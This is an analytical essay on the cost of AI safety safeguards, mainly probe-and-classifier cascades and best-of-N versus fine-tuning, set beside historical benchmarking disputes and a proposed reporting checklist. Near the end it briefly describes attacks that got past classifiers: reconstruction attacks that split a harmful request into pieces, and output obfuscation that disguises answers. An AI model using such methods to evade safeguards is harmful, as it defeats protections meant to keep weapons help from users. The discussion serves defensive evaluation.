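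The probe, a weighted sum, did better than the language model it replaced as the first stage on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, and almost as well as the Haiku-sized classifier. The probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so the final system averages their scores on the exchanges that the probe passes on. On the recorded exchanges, a cascade of this kind was more robust than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The deployed system passes on a larger share of traffic, and it uses about one-eighteenth of the computation needed to run the same classifier on everything.

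The probe scores every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange. A harmful conversation may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag such openings. The researchers weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z_t), using scores averaged over 16 tokens. This gives little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless and much more to confident false alarms.

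Google reported similar savings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). The paper tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found them more than 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model as the classifier. Passing about 8% of queries from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either one alone, though with wide margins of error. It also reports outperforming Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Passing on 8% of queries would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them, so the fiftieth probably describes a stricter setting that passes on about 2%.

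### Measured overhead of a probe

A probe that adds very little computation can still slow a service down. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a Reflection AI model that uses 23 billion parameters per token. The probe adds about 0.0015% to the model's FLOPs. When it ran on the same four GPUs as Beam, with 64 simultaneous users, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. This happened partly because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it.

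Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss of throughput to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But the operator pays for five GPUs instead of four, so throughput per GPU falls by about 20%. Anyone who pays by the GPU-hour would do better with four GPUs and the 4.8% loss, unless the fifth GPU can serve several copies of the model. Alfano and colleagues note this trade-off.

The second stage of a cascade also adds delay, though only to the queries it receives. When the first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average delay may hardly change, but the slowest 1% of requests could be mostly escalated ones.

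### What the first stage misses

An attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. If the first stage passes on a share d₁ of attacks and the second catches a share d₂ of those, the cascade catches

d₁ · d₂

With d₁ at 90%, even a perfect second stage leaves one attack in ten undetected. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this design may give attackers an easier target, since they need only fool the weaker model.

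The share of attacks missed can also vary greatly with the type of attack. The main probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 3% of attacks placed in very long prompts but 42% of those rewritten by an automated attacker. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% and 21%, respectively. The probe's rates apply when it decides alone. In a cascade, the developer can lower the probe's threshold so that it sends more attacks on for a second check, but it will also send on more harmless traffic.

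The fraction f therefore depends partly on how low the miss rate has to be. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first stage of their two-stage cascade to pass on the vast majority of known attacks, and the 10% followed from that. Passing on more traffic raises the total cost by a larger proportion when the first stage is a probe, because almost all of the cost is then in the second stage. Doubling the traffic passed on roughly doubles the total, though it remains far lower than with the older first stage.

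The tests by human attackers give some reassurance, but they found few vulnerabilities to compare. The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the previous generation had 13 in 695,000. If both had the same underlying rate, the final system would have done this well about 15% of the time. The comparison also mixes different guarded models, and the researchers changed half of the questions and the rewards partway through. Experts working outside the reward program found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across all the questions, and the table's rate doesn't include them.

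### Choosing the baseline

The paper's abstract gives a 40-fold cost reduction. This compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which cost more than the system it replaced. The table supports several other figures:

| Baseline | Relative cost | Saving with the final system |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 43-fold |
| Last generation | 100 | 29-fold |
| Updated classifier on all traffic | 50 to 64 | 14- to 18-fold |
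| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8-fold |

The third row isn't in the paper. It follows from the two estimates of how much the updated classifier saved. It isolates the gain from putting a probe in front of an up-to-date classifier. An organization still running the previous-generation system would see a 29-fold saving. The 40-fold figure is correct for the baseline named in the abstract, but few operators would have been using that baseline.

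Refusals show the same effect. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38% from 2025, which was the increase over an unguarded model for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The final rate is 32% lower than the 0.073% in the 2026 table, but 39% higher than the two-stage cascade's 0.036%, a rise of 140 refusals per million queries. At the 50 cents per refusal assumed earlier, the extra refusals would cost users $70. The accompanying saving in computation would be about $3,900 at 2025 traffic and prices, so the last step still looks worthwhile.

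A safeguard's percentage overhead also depends on the cost of the model it protects. A check that costs $1 per thousand queries adds 10% if the model costs $10 for those queries and 1% if it costs $100. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The researchers measured refusals on a month of traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a fifth of Opus 4's list price. If the check costs the same for both models and list prices are proportional to computation, 1% on Opus would be about 5% on Sonnet.

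It is therefore risky to compare 23.7% and 1% directly. If the final system costs 1% as much as Opus 4 and 3.5% as much as the previous generation, the previous generation would cost about 29% as much as Opus 4. That is more than the 23.7% for a similar system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it should be much less because Sonnet is cheaper than Opus 4. Rounding could explain some of this, since 0.6% would also round to 1%, but the two papers probably also count costs differently. The 29-fold saving is the safer figure because both costs come from the same table.

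### What the percentages leave out

All of these overheads are per use, so they exclude generating the synthetic examples, training the classifiers and probes, and paying people to attack the resulting systems. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system alone, with top rewards of up to $35,000.

The 2025 program paid out $95,000 in rewards, about $20 for each estimated hour of attack. A laboratory would count the $95,000, while a study from society's perspective would count the attackers' time, much of which was unpaid. The 2025 classifiers cost $15,900 per million exchanges to run, so their running cost equals the rewards after about 6 million exchanges. A safeguard 29 times cheaper to run would reach that amount after about 170 million exchanges. As the running cost per exchange falls, the omitted fixed costs become a larger share of the total.

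For a probe, the main fixed cost may be labels. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on 2.1 billion tokens of conversation, divided into about a million chunks. Passing the text through Beam once takes about 10²⁰ FLOPs, or $320 at the training price used earlier. They labeled each chunk with several calls to a language model. At a hypothetical one cent per chunk, the labels would cost $10,000. They also compared 648 probe configurations before choosing one. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and they designed new probes partly to avoid that cost.

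A probe, unlike a text classifier, works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. The developer can use the same training examples for probes and classifiers, so the cost of those examples is shared.

Some published costs are not measurements. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld the true costs of their methods "for commercial reasons" and gave illustrative ones instead. They compared a probe with a retrained copy of the guarded model's last layer, and assumed that the probe cost 0.1% as much as the guarded model and the retrained layer 4.25%. The retrained layer detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier costing 25%, and the better probes did about as well as a classifier costing 2%.

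They concluded that the probe is the better first stage when the total overhead must stay below 5%. If the second stage uses as much compute as the guarded model, a 5% budget leaves enough to pass on 4.9% of traffic after running the probe, but only 0.75% after running the retrained layer. If the layer's overhead were really 2%, the budget would allow 3% of traffic to be passed on, and the layer's better detection might make it the better choice. Readers can check this reasoning, but they need the real numbers to check the conclusion.

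### A 100-fold check on one action in a thousand

By the same formula, even a very expensive safeguard could be affordable if it applies to few enough actions. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) proposes reserving costly, specialized AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If the safer treatment costs 100 times as much as the ordinary one and applies to 0.1% of actions, the added cost is 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. Gooen argues that the usual objection to such treatments, that competitors who skip them can charge less, assumes the developer pays the extra cost on every action.

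The result is sensitive to the fraction. At 1% of actions, still a small share, the added cost is 99%. The method of selection therefore has to be cheap and very precise. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is critical and that a selector finds 95% of those. The added cost then depends mainly on how often the selector picks an ordinary action by mistake:

| Ordinary actions selected by mistake | Share of all actions selected | Added cost |
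|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 108% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 504% |

Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so it would be far too imprecise to trigger a 100-fold treatment by itself. It works in the cascade because the second stage uses less compute than an ordinary answer. The full system flags only 0.05% of queries, and giving those a 100-fold treatment would add about 5% to total compute. A chain of increasingly strict checks can thus be precise enough for the argument to hold, at least for questions about weapons. Critical actions may be harder to recognize when the danger depends on the setting. For example, a database command that is routine on a test machine can be disastrous on a hospital's records.

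Gooen suggests two ways to find the critical actions. The first is to get better at judging which tasks matter most, starting with obvious cases such as frontier model development. The second is to design work so that the critical steps happen in few places, as companies do when they give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. The second approach needs no classifier to predict which actions are dangerous, because an agent without the right permission can't take them. But it requires redesigning the work, and people and agents have to spend time on requests.

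Gooen accepts that the argument would fail if risk were spread across too many tasks to be concentrated, but doesn't expect this. If the selector finds critical actions at the same rate regardless of how risky each one is, the treatment can remove at most the share of risk in critical actions multiplied by the share of those actions that the selector finds. For example, if the critical 0.1% of actions carry 90% of the risk and the selector finds 95% of them, the treatment removes at most 86% of the risk. If they carry 20%, the same spending removes at most 19%.

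## Rules that computing adopted for fair benchmarks

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections were flawed because they used a weak baseline or left out a cost. Computer engineers and researchers have argued over both problems since the 1980s, and some of the rules they adopted would suit safety methods with little change.

### Parallel computers against Cray supercomputers

Around 1990, many researchers were moving scientific programs from conventional supercomputers, such as Cray's, to parallel machines that split a job among many processors. Their papers often reported that the parallel version was much faster. *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991), a satire by a NASA researcher, gave mock advice on how to get such results. An author could compare tuned parallel code with untuned Cray code, or time the parallel machine when it was idle and the Cray when it was busy.

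Another of the twelve ways was to inflate the operation count. Parallel programs often repeat calculations on each processor, and counting the repeats raises the number of operations per second. Suppose a conventional program needs 10¹² operations and takes 100 seconds, while a parallel one performs 5 × 10¹² operations in 200 seconds. The parallel program's rate is 2.5 times as high, although it takes twice as long to produce the same answer.

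Bailey later described real cases, without naming the researchers, in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (2009). In one of them, a paper on a defense application plotted running time against the number of objects the program handled. The raw data included these times:

| Objects | Parallel machine | Conventional machine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 min 18 s | 16 s |
| 160 | 15 min 7 s | 2 min 11 s |
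| 990 | 21 min 32 s | 19 min |
| 9,600 | 31 min 36 s | 3 h 12 min (estimate) |

The conventional machine was faster in all five tests that both machines ran. The parallel machine was faster only at 9,600 objects, where the conventional machine's time was extrapolated from a smaller run of code that the authors admitted they had not optimized. The graph joined each machine's last two points with a straight line, and the lines cross at about 1,100 objects, so the parallel machine appeared faster across almost 90% of the graph.

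Bailey proposed nine guidelines. Under them, authors should tune both sides of a comparison to a comparable level, report measurements instead of projections, and count operations by the best practical sequential method, so that wasted work is not counted as performance. An abstract that makes a performance claim should also state any important qualification. The guidelines work only if authors and reviewers apply them, and "comparable" tuning is hard to check unless a paper reports how much tuning each side received.

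### The 100-fold advantage of graphics chips

Twenty years later, papers were claiming that graphics chips (GPUs) ran certain calculations 10 to 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors (CPUs). *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) tested 14 such calculations on an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU, with code carefully optimized for each. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast.

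| Calculation | Earlier claim | With both sides tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | 114 times | 5 times |
| Pricing of stock options | 50 times | 1.8 times |
| Sparse matrix multiplication | 50 times | 1.9 times |
| Fourier transform | 40 times | 3 times |
| Histogram | 40 times | 1.8 times |

The earlier studies also used different chips, so tuning explains only part of the difference. Some compared a fast GPU with a laptop processor. Still, the hardware specifications alone were reason to doubt a 114-fold advantage for the fluid simulation. Its speed depends on memory bandwidth, and the GTX280 had only about 4.4 times as much as the Core i7. Between comparable chips, most of such an advantage would have to come from the software.

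The correction had weaknesses too. Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which sells CPUs. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, objected that they had compared a recent Intel processor with a two-year-old GPU. But Lee and colleagues also left out the time to move data to and from the GPU, which favored the GPU. The GPU's average speedup also depends on the type of mean used. The published measurements give a geometric mean of 2.5 but an arithmetic mean of 3.6, because the GPU was about 15 times as fast on one calculation.

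A safety comparison has the same problem when researchers work for months on their own method but run the competing one with default settings, or when the only baseline for a reasoning model is full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.

### One thread against 128 cores

The next dispute concerned systems that spread the analysis of large networks, such as the links between Twitter users, over many processor cores. Their designers usually showed that the systems "scaled", meaning they ran faster with more cores. *Scalability! But at what COST?* (McSherry, Isard and Murray, 2015) compared the systems' published running times with those of simple programs running on a single laptop core.

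One task was to run 20 rounds of PageRank, which scores the importance of each node in a network. Another was to find connected components, the groups of nodes joined by links.

| System | Cores | PageRank, Twitter | Connected components, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 s | 1,784 s |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 s | 200 s |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 s | 251 s |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 s | 242 s |
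| Simple program | 1 | 300 s | 153 s |
| Improved program | 1 | 110 s | 15 s |

GraphLab ran PageRank slightly faster than the simple program, but it used 128 cores for 249 seconds, or about 32,000 core-seconds, to do work that one core did in 300 seconds. The improved PageRank program reads the links in a better order and keeps them in memory. Sorting the links takes another 179 seconds, so GraphLab would still be faster for a single analysis. But the links need sorting only once, so the improved program takes less total time from the second analysis of the same network onward.

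A wasteful program can scale better than an efficient one. Suppose a program has 10 seconds of necessary work that must run on one core and 990 seconds of unnecessary work that can be divided among cores. With 100 cores, its running time falls from 1,000 seconds to 19.9, a 50-fold speedup. A program without the unnecessary work takes 10 seconds on any number of cores, so it shows no speedup.

McSherry and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called COST, the number of cores a system needs before it outperforms a competent single-threaded program. On PageRank, the Naiad system needed 16 cores and GraphLab needed 512. GraphX never outperformed the single-threaded program in the published measurements, so they called its COST unbounded. They acknowledged that their comparisons were not always fair, since a system may offer other benefits, such as continuing to work when a machine fails. The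 measure also depends on the test, because an author can choose a problem too large for one computer.

Safety researchers could report a similar number, the smallest N at which best-of-N outperforms a single answer from a competently fine-tuned model. In the LARA study's test on Llama, Safe-RLHF scored better than best-of-20, so N would have to be above 20, if any value is enough. A curve showing that safety improves with N doesn't show this number.

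### The database benchmark wars

Reporting rules had the most influence in the market for database systems, where sellers had the most money at stake. In the mid-1980s, vendors used a test called TP1 to advertise how many bank transactions their systems could process per second. In *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, Shanley (1998) faults TP1 for leaving out the network and the people at the terminals, which made systems look faster, and for being run without supervision.

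In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 colleagues published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It included the network and users, and required 95% of transactions to finish in under a second. Vendors that claimed higher speeds had to use larger databases, so they couldn't shrink the problem to fit in memory. They also had to publish the system's total cost over five years.

Vendors responded by dropping the requirements they disliked and advertising the results anyway. In August 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which issued its own version of the test, TPC-A, the following year. Anyone who published a result had to release a full disclosure report with the test data. The first result, in 1990, was 33 transactions per second at $25,500 per transaction per second, and the highest was 3,692 at $4,873.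 Shanley attributes the 111-fold rise in speed partly to better products and partly to vendors learning how to run the test.

The TPC's members soon disagreed about which costs to count. Some wanted to test the database server alone, and in 1990 they won approval for TPC-B, which again left out the network and terminals. Opponents had pointed out that this would lower the price per transaction in two ways, by removing equipment from the price and by reducing the load on the server. A safety study gets a similar double benefit if it omits the cost of its verifier and then uses the same verifier to judge the results.

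Another dispute followed in 1993, when the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database only to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which didn't mention such features. The TPC never ruled on the accusation, but it banned "benchmark specials", features or prices that improve a test result without being useful to customers. It also began requiring a certified auditor to approve each result before publication. Oracle withdrew its results by October 1994.

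### Price per unit of performance

The TPC still divides the total price of a system by its performance. Its pricing specification (TPC, 2023) sets a default period of three years and requires the vendor to list hardware, software and maintenance line by line. The price must be available to any customer, so individually negotiated discounts don't count. The TPC's *Third Party Pricing Guideline* requires the total to be within 2% of what a customer would pay, and suggests checking that another sales representative would offer a similar discount on a configuration with 5% more of some parts.

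These rules make many tricks harder but don't prevent all of them. DeWitt and Levine (2008), in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, a history of Gray's benchmark, warn that vendors can manipulate costs through discounts. They also report that customers almost never reproduce vendors' speeds, perhaps because vendors tune their systems better. Gray considered counting staff and electricity but counted only hardware and software, so a system that needs several extra administrators can still have a low price per transaction.

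The ratio can also mislead an honest buyer. In the results that Gray published in 1985, the best system handled 400 transactions per second at $40,000 per transaction per second, and the next handled 100 at $60,000. A bank that needs only 100 would pay $16 million for the first system and $6 million for the second. The second system is the better purchase for that bank, despite its worse ratio. Similarly, a safety method with a good average cost per harmful answer prevented may be the wrong choice.

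### Latency limits and tuning budgets

MLPerf Inference, a set of tests for systems that run AI models, has a response-time rule like DebitCredit's. In its server test, queries arrive at random times, and the score is the highest query rate at which the system answers nearly all of them, typically 99%, within a set time. A system therefore can't raise its score by collecting batches so large that users wait too long.

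Such a limit can greatly increase the cost of extra work. Suppose a server handles one query at a time, the average query takes s seconds, and service times follow an exponential distribution. If λ queries arrive per second, 99% of them finish within

ln(100) / (1/s − λ)

seconds, including the time in the queue. With a limit of 10 seconds and s = 1, the server can accept 0.54 queries per second. If a safety method doubles s to 2, it can accept only 0.04, so the operator needs nearly 14 times as many such servers. Real services lose less, because many chips share one queue and process queries in batches, but a FLOP count would show only a doubling.

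A time limit that applies to 99% of queries also leaves the slowest 1% unrestricted. An operator could escalate 0.9% of queries to a check that takes a minute and still meet a ten-second limit. A submitter can also optimize a system for the models in the test, which may not improve its performance on other models.

The AlgoPerf benchmark measures how long an algorithm takes to train a neural network to a set quality on fixed hardware. Its two tracks address unequal tuning. In one, each entrant submits a range of settings, and the organizers draw the same number of trials from every range. The other allows no outside tuning, so any time an algorithm spends adjusting its own settings counts toward its measured time.

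A method that gets more tuning trials is more likely to produce the best result, even if it is no better than its rival. The Ultra-DPO paper lists 100 combinations of settings for its own method and 15 for PPO. If the two methods were equally good and results varied only by chance, the method with 100 trials would have an 87% chance of producing the best of the 115 results. Equal trial budgets remove this advantage, but an entrant can still run hundreds of private trials and then submit a very narrow range of settings. AlgoPerf partly counters this by adding altered tasks that entrants haven't seen.

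### Cost in the evaluation of AI agents

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. At the time, researchers ranked agents mostly by accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues re-evaluated three elaborate coding agents on 164 short programming problems, alongside some very simple alternatives. One alternative, "warming", prompted GPT-4 for a solution up to five times, with more randomness each time, and stopped when the code passed the example tests.

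Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. The papers that introduced these agents hadn't compared them with such simple baselines, so they couldn't show whether the gains came from planning and reflection or from repeated attempts. This result depends on example tests that reveal wrong answers at almost no cost, and safety work mostly lacks such tests.

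Kapoor and colleagues also separated fixed costs from per-use costs. On a question-answering test, they searched for shorter prompts that kept accuracy about the same. With GPT-3.5, the shorter prompts cut the cost of each use by 53%, and the savings covered the cost of the search within 1,350 tasks.

"AI Agents That Matter" argues that the right unit of cost depends on the purpose. A scientist who wants to know why one model is better can compare computation, which doesn't change when a company cuts its prices. A company choosing a product needs to compare prices in dollars. Mistral used the number of active parameters to show that its models were cheap to run. On that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B cost about as much as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

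Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, put these recommendations into practice. They ran nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. For each test, the leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the frontier.

The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine tests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven. On one web-browsing test, two combinations of model and software differed by two percentage points in accuracy and ninefold in cost ($171 against $1,577). In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Bailey's guideline on abstracts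 was meant for overstatements like this.

The choice of unit also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight tests when the leaderboard measured cost in tokens, but in only one when it used dollars. Prices can change quickly. For example, OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since its release. Publishing both token counts and prices lets readers update the results.

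The leaderboard doesn't report latency, because running hundreds of evaluations at once caused delays that ordinary users wouldn't see. An agent that gives no answer gets the same zero for accuracy as one that leaks a user's credit card number, so Kapoor and colleagues separately checked the run records for dangerous actions.

Some newer work follows the same practice. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents, reports a score and a recorded model cost for every completed evaluation. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find the causes of faults, publishes its token prices and plots accuracy against cost, with error bars for both. It lists a separate price for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed. For three of its four models, that price is a tenth of the normal one. An agent rereads much of the same text at every step, so a cost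 estimate that ignored caching could be several times too high.

### A reporting list for safety comparisons

A paper that compares safety methods could apply these lessons by reporting the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The simplest competent alternative, in an up-to-date version |
| Tuning effort | Number of trial runs for every method, including the baseline |
| Fixed costs | Data, staff and training computation, with shared costs marked |
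| Per-use costs | Extra tokens and dollars per million queries |
| Verifier | Its size, and its share of both kinds of cost |
| Latency | Time to first text and total time, at the median and for the slowest 1% |
| Volume and lifetime | Expected queries, and time until the model's replacement |
| Safety and usefulness | Attack success rate, over-refusal and capability at every setting |
| Hardware and prices | Chip, utilization, rent and wages, with the date |

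An invented example applies the list. A laboratory wants to protect a chat model with 8 billion parameters and compares LoRA fine-tuning on refusals with best-of-N, which uses a new scorer with 1 billion parameters. Prompts have 100 tokens and answers have 400. The laboratory rents A100 chips at $1.50 an hour, runs them at 40% of peak speed and pays staff $100 an hour. It expects a million queries a day for 180 days.

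| Item | LoRA, three passes | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, including trials | 12 | 12, for the scorer |
| Data | 10,000 written examples, $10,000 | 20,000 comparisons, $2,000 |
| Staff time | 80 hours, $8,000 | 40 hours, $4,000 |
| Training computation | $19 | $5 |
| Total fixed cost | $18,019 | $6,005 |
| Added cost per million queries | $2, from 10% longer answers | $177, including $27 for scoring |
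| First text, median | 0.1 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| First text, slowest 1% | 0.4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Total time, median | 3.6 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Total time, slowest 1% | 9 seconds | 8 seconds |

The laboratory measures safety and over-refusal at several settings. Capability on ordinary tasks stays within one percentage point of the original at every setting.

| Setting | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
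|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 30% | 0.2% |
| LoRA, one pass | 11% | 0.3% |
| LoRA, three passes | 6% | 0.5% |
| Best-of-4 | 9% | 0.4% |
| Best-of-8 | 6% | 0.5% |

Three passes of LoRA match best-of-8 on both measures, so the laboratory can compare their costs. Their total costs are equal at about 69 million queries. Over the expected 180 million, LoRA costs about $18,400 and best-of-8 about $37,900. At a tenth of that traffic, LoRA would cost $18,100 and best-of-8 $9,200.

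Omitting items from the list would change the result. If the laboratory left out the cost of developing and running the scorer, the break-even volume would rise to 121 million queries. If it compared three passes of LoRA with best-of-4, which is cheaper but less safe, the break-even volume would be 158 million. If the product had to show its first text within two seconds, the laboratory would have to reject best-of-8 at any volume.

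Small errors in the measured over-refusal rate could matter more than any of these. If LoRA's true rate were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, it would refuse another 1,000 harmless requests per million. At 50 cents each, those refusals would cost users $500, almost three times what LoRA saves in computation. To tell the two rates apart reliably, the laboratory would have to test each method on at least 40,000 harmless requests.

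### Ranges and ratios instead of exact costs

One objection to such a list is its expense. According to Shanley, companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, running TPC tests. Most entries for a safety study would cost little, because the researchers already know their hardware, token counts and number of trial runs. The expensive parts are tuning the baseline and testing several settings. A small research group could test fewer settings and limit its claim to those.

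Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. A company's true cost per query can reveal its profit margins or the size of its models, and Anthropic's researchers withheld the costs of their probes for that reason. After an early benchmark embarrassed the major database vendors, all of them except IBM added license terms that banned customers from publishing test results. DeWitt and Levine explain that the TPC therefore had to rely on the vendors' own results.

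Partial disclosure can still be useful. Gray got vendors to supply results for his 1985 paper by promising not to name their systems, which appeared under labels such as "Lean and Mean" and "Funny". Readers learned that the cost per transaction differed tenfold between systems, and each vendor could compare its own system with the others.

A range is often enough for a decision. Suppose the laboratory in the example reports only that LoRA's additional fixed cost is between $8,000 and $16,000, and that best-of-8 costs between $120 and $250 more per million queries. The break-even volume is then between 32 million and 133 million queries. A service that expects 180 million queries should choose LoRA, and one that expects 18 million should choose best-of-8. Only a service that expects a volume within the break-even range needs more precise figures.

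The laboratory could hide its prices altogether by expressing every cost as a number of ordinary answers from the unprotected model. LoRA's additional fixed cost equals about 447 million answers, and best-of-8 costs about 6.5 answers more per query than LoRA. Dividing the first number by the second gives the same 69 million queries without revealing a dollar figure.

A ratio is useful only if readers know its baseline, as with the 40-fold saving from Anthropic's classifiers. The limit Qiu and colleagues chose for their efficiency score similarly affected their rankings. Readers also can't check a ratio if both of its parts are secret. A laboratory could give the underlying figures to an outside auditor and publish only the ratios, with the auditor's confirmation that they are correct.

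## How laboratories choose between the two kinds of spending

An organization can use the figures from such a reporting list to decide which safeguards to buy. The right choice depends heavily on how much it uses its model, as three invented cases show. All three assume the prices from earlier sections ($1.50 an hour for an A100 at 40% of its peak speed and $100 an hour for staff), prompts of 100 tokens, and answers of 400 tokens.

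### Ten thousand queries

Suppose a research group wants to run 10,000 queries through an open model with 8 billion parameters. It can either download a public scorer with 1 billion parameters and use best-of-8, or fine-tune the model with LoRA on a public set of refusals. Setting up the scorer takes 8 hours of staff time, and fine-tuning takes 20.

| Item | Best-of-8 | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $800 | $2,000 |
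| Training computation, including trial runs | $0 | $19 |
| Added computation for 10,000 queries | $1.77 | $0.02 |
| Total | $802 | $2,019 |

Best-of-8 is cheaper than LoRA, almost entirely because it costs less in wages. It adds more than six times the computation of an ordinary answer to every query, but that extra computation costs less than $2 for 10,000 queries. LoRA would break even only after about 7 million queries, so Best-of-8 would still be cheaper if the group's traffic were several hundred times its estimate.

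The group avoids training costs only because someone else has already paid for the scorer. It also has to test whether the two methods are equally safe and useful. If someone has published a safely fine-tuned version of the same model, downloading it may be cheaper than either method.

### Ten million queries

A company expects 10 million queries to its own copy of the same model. Building safeguards from scratch would cost it $18,019 for LoRA or $6,005 for best-of-8, the fixed costs from the previous section's example. It could instead install a public safety classifier with 1 billion parameters, which takes 40 hours of staff time. Suppose all three methods stop the same share of attacks, but the classifier refuses an additional 0.6% of harmless requests and the other two an additional 0.3%. As before, each false refusal costs a user 50 cents.

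| Item | LoRA | Best-of-8 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $18,019 | $6,005 | $4,000 |
| Added computation for 10 million queries | $20 | $1,770 | $34 |
| Company's total | $18,039 | $7,775 | $4,034 |
| Cost of false refusals to users | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Total including users | $33,039 | $22,775 | $34,034 |

The classifier costs the company less than any other method, but it is the most expensive when users' time is included. It would be the cheapest on both measures if it added less than about 0.37% false refusals. Measuring that rate accurately is worth more to this company than any saving in computation.

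LoRA is not the cheapest option for the company because 10 million queries is far below its break-even volume. If an earlier project had already paid for the $10,000 of written examples and three-quarters of the staff time, those costs would be sunk, and LoRA would cost the company only $2,039, less than either alternative.

### A billion queries a day

A hypothetical frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable models) serves a billion queries a day for 180 days. Its model uses 100 billion parameters per token, so ordinary serving costs about $60 million over the period. The laboratory can run best-of-8 on every query, give the model further safety training, or install a classifier cascade that starts with a probe. The fixed costs in the table are invented. The safety training adds 50 tokens to each answer, the best-of-8 scorer is an eighth of the model's size, and the cascade adds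 1% to the cost of serving, as Anthropic reported for its own cascade.

| Method | Fixed cost | Added computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 on all queries | $5 million | $399 million | $404 million |
| Safety training | $20 million | $6 million | $26 million |
| Probe and cascade | $5 million | $0.6 million | $5.6 million |

Safety training becomes cheaper in total than best-of-8 within a week, but never cheaper than the cascade, which costs less both to set up and to run. High volume therefore doesn't rule out inference-time methods if they cost little enough per use.

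The premise that the two methods provide equal safety is weak. Anthropic built its classifier cascade to stop help with a few kinds of weapons, whereas safety training affects how a model handles every request, including many that no classifier covers. A laboratory of this size will therefore probably want both.

| Premise | Research group | Company | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal safety and usefulness | Needs a test | Fails for the classifier, which refuses more | Fails for the cascade, which covers fewer harms |
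| No training cost | Holds, with a public scorer | Holds for the classifier only | Fails |
| Small cost per use | Hardly matters | Holds for the classifier | Holds for the cascade |
| Few enough uses | Holds | Holds | Fails for best-of-8 |

### Repair and coverage

These totals leave out how quickly a laboratory can respond to a new attack. Suppose a new jailbreak draws one harmful answer per million queries from the frontier laboratory's model, or 1,000 a day. If retraining and testing take 3 days for a classifier and 30 for the main model, the classifier is ready 27 days sooner and prevents 27,000 harmful answers in that time. If preventing each one is worth $20, the amount a laboratory would pay in an earlier example, the faster repair is worth $540,000. If each is instead valued at the $200 of damage it did to other people in that example, the faster repair is worth $5.4 million, almost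 the whole cost of the cascade.

Defending against some attacks takes more than new training data. Anthropic found two kinds that its 2025 classifiers handled poorly. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering them through a computer program, and have the model reassemble them. Output obfuscation has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The classifiers read prompts and answers separately and could not connect the two, so Anthropic redesigned the system. The new version appeared about a year after the old one.

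Some of these attacks also made the model less useful to the attackers, lowering its score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as little as 32%. A simple attack success rate doesn't measure this loss because it counts a poor harmful answer the same as a good one.

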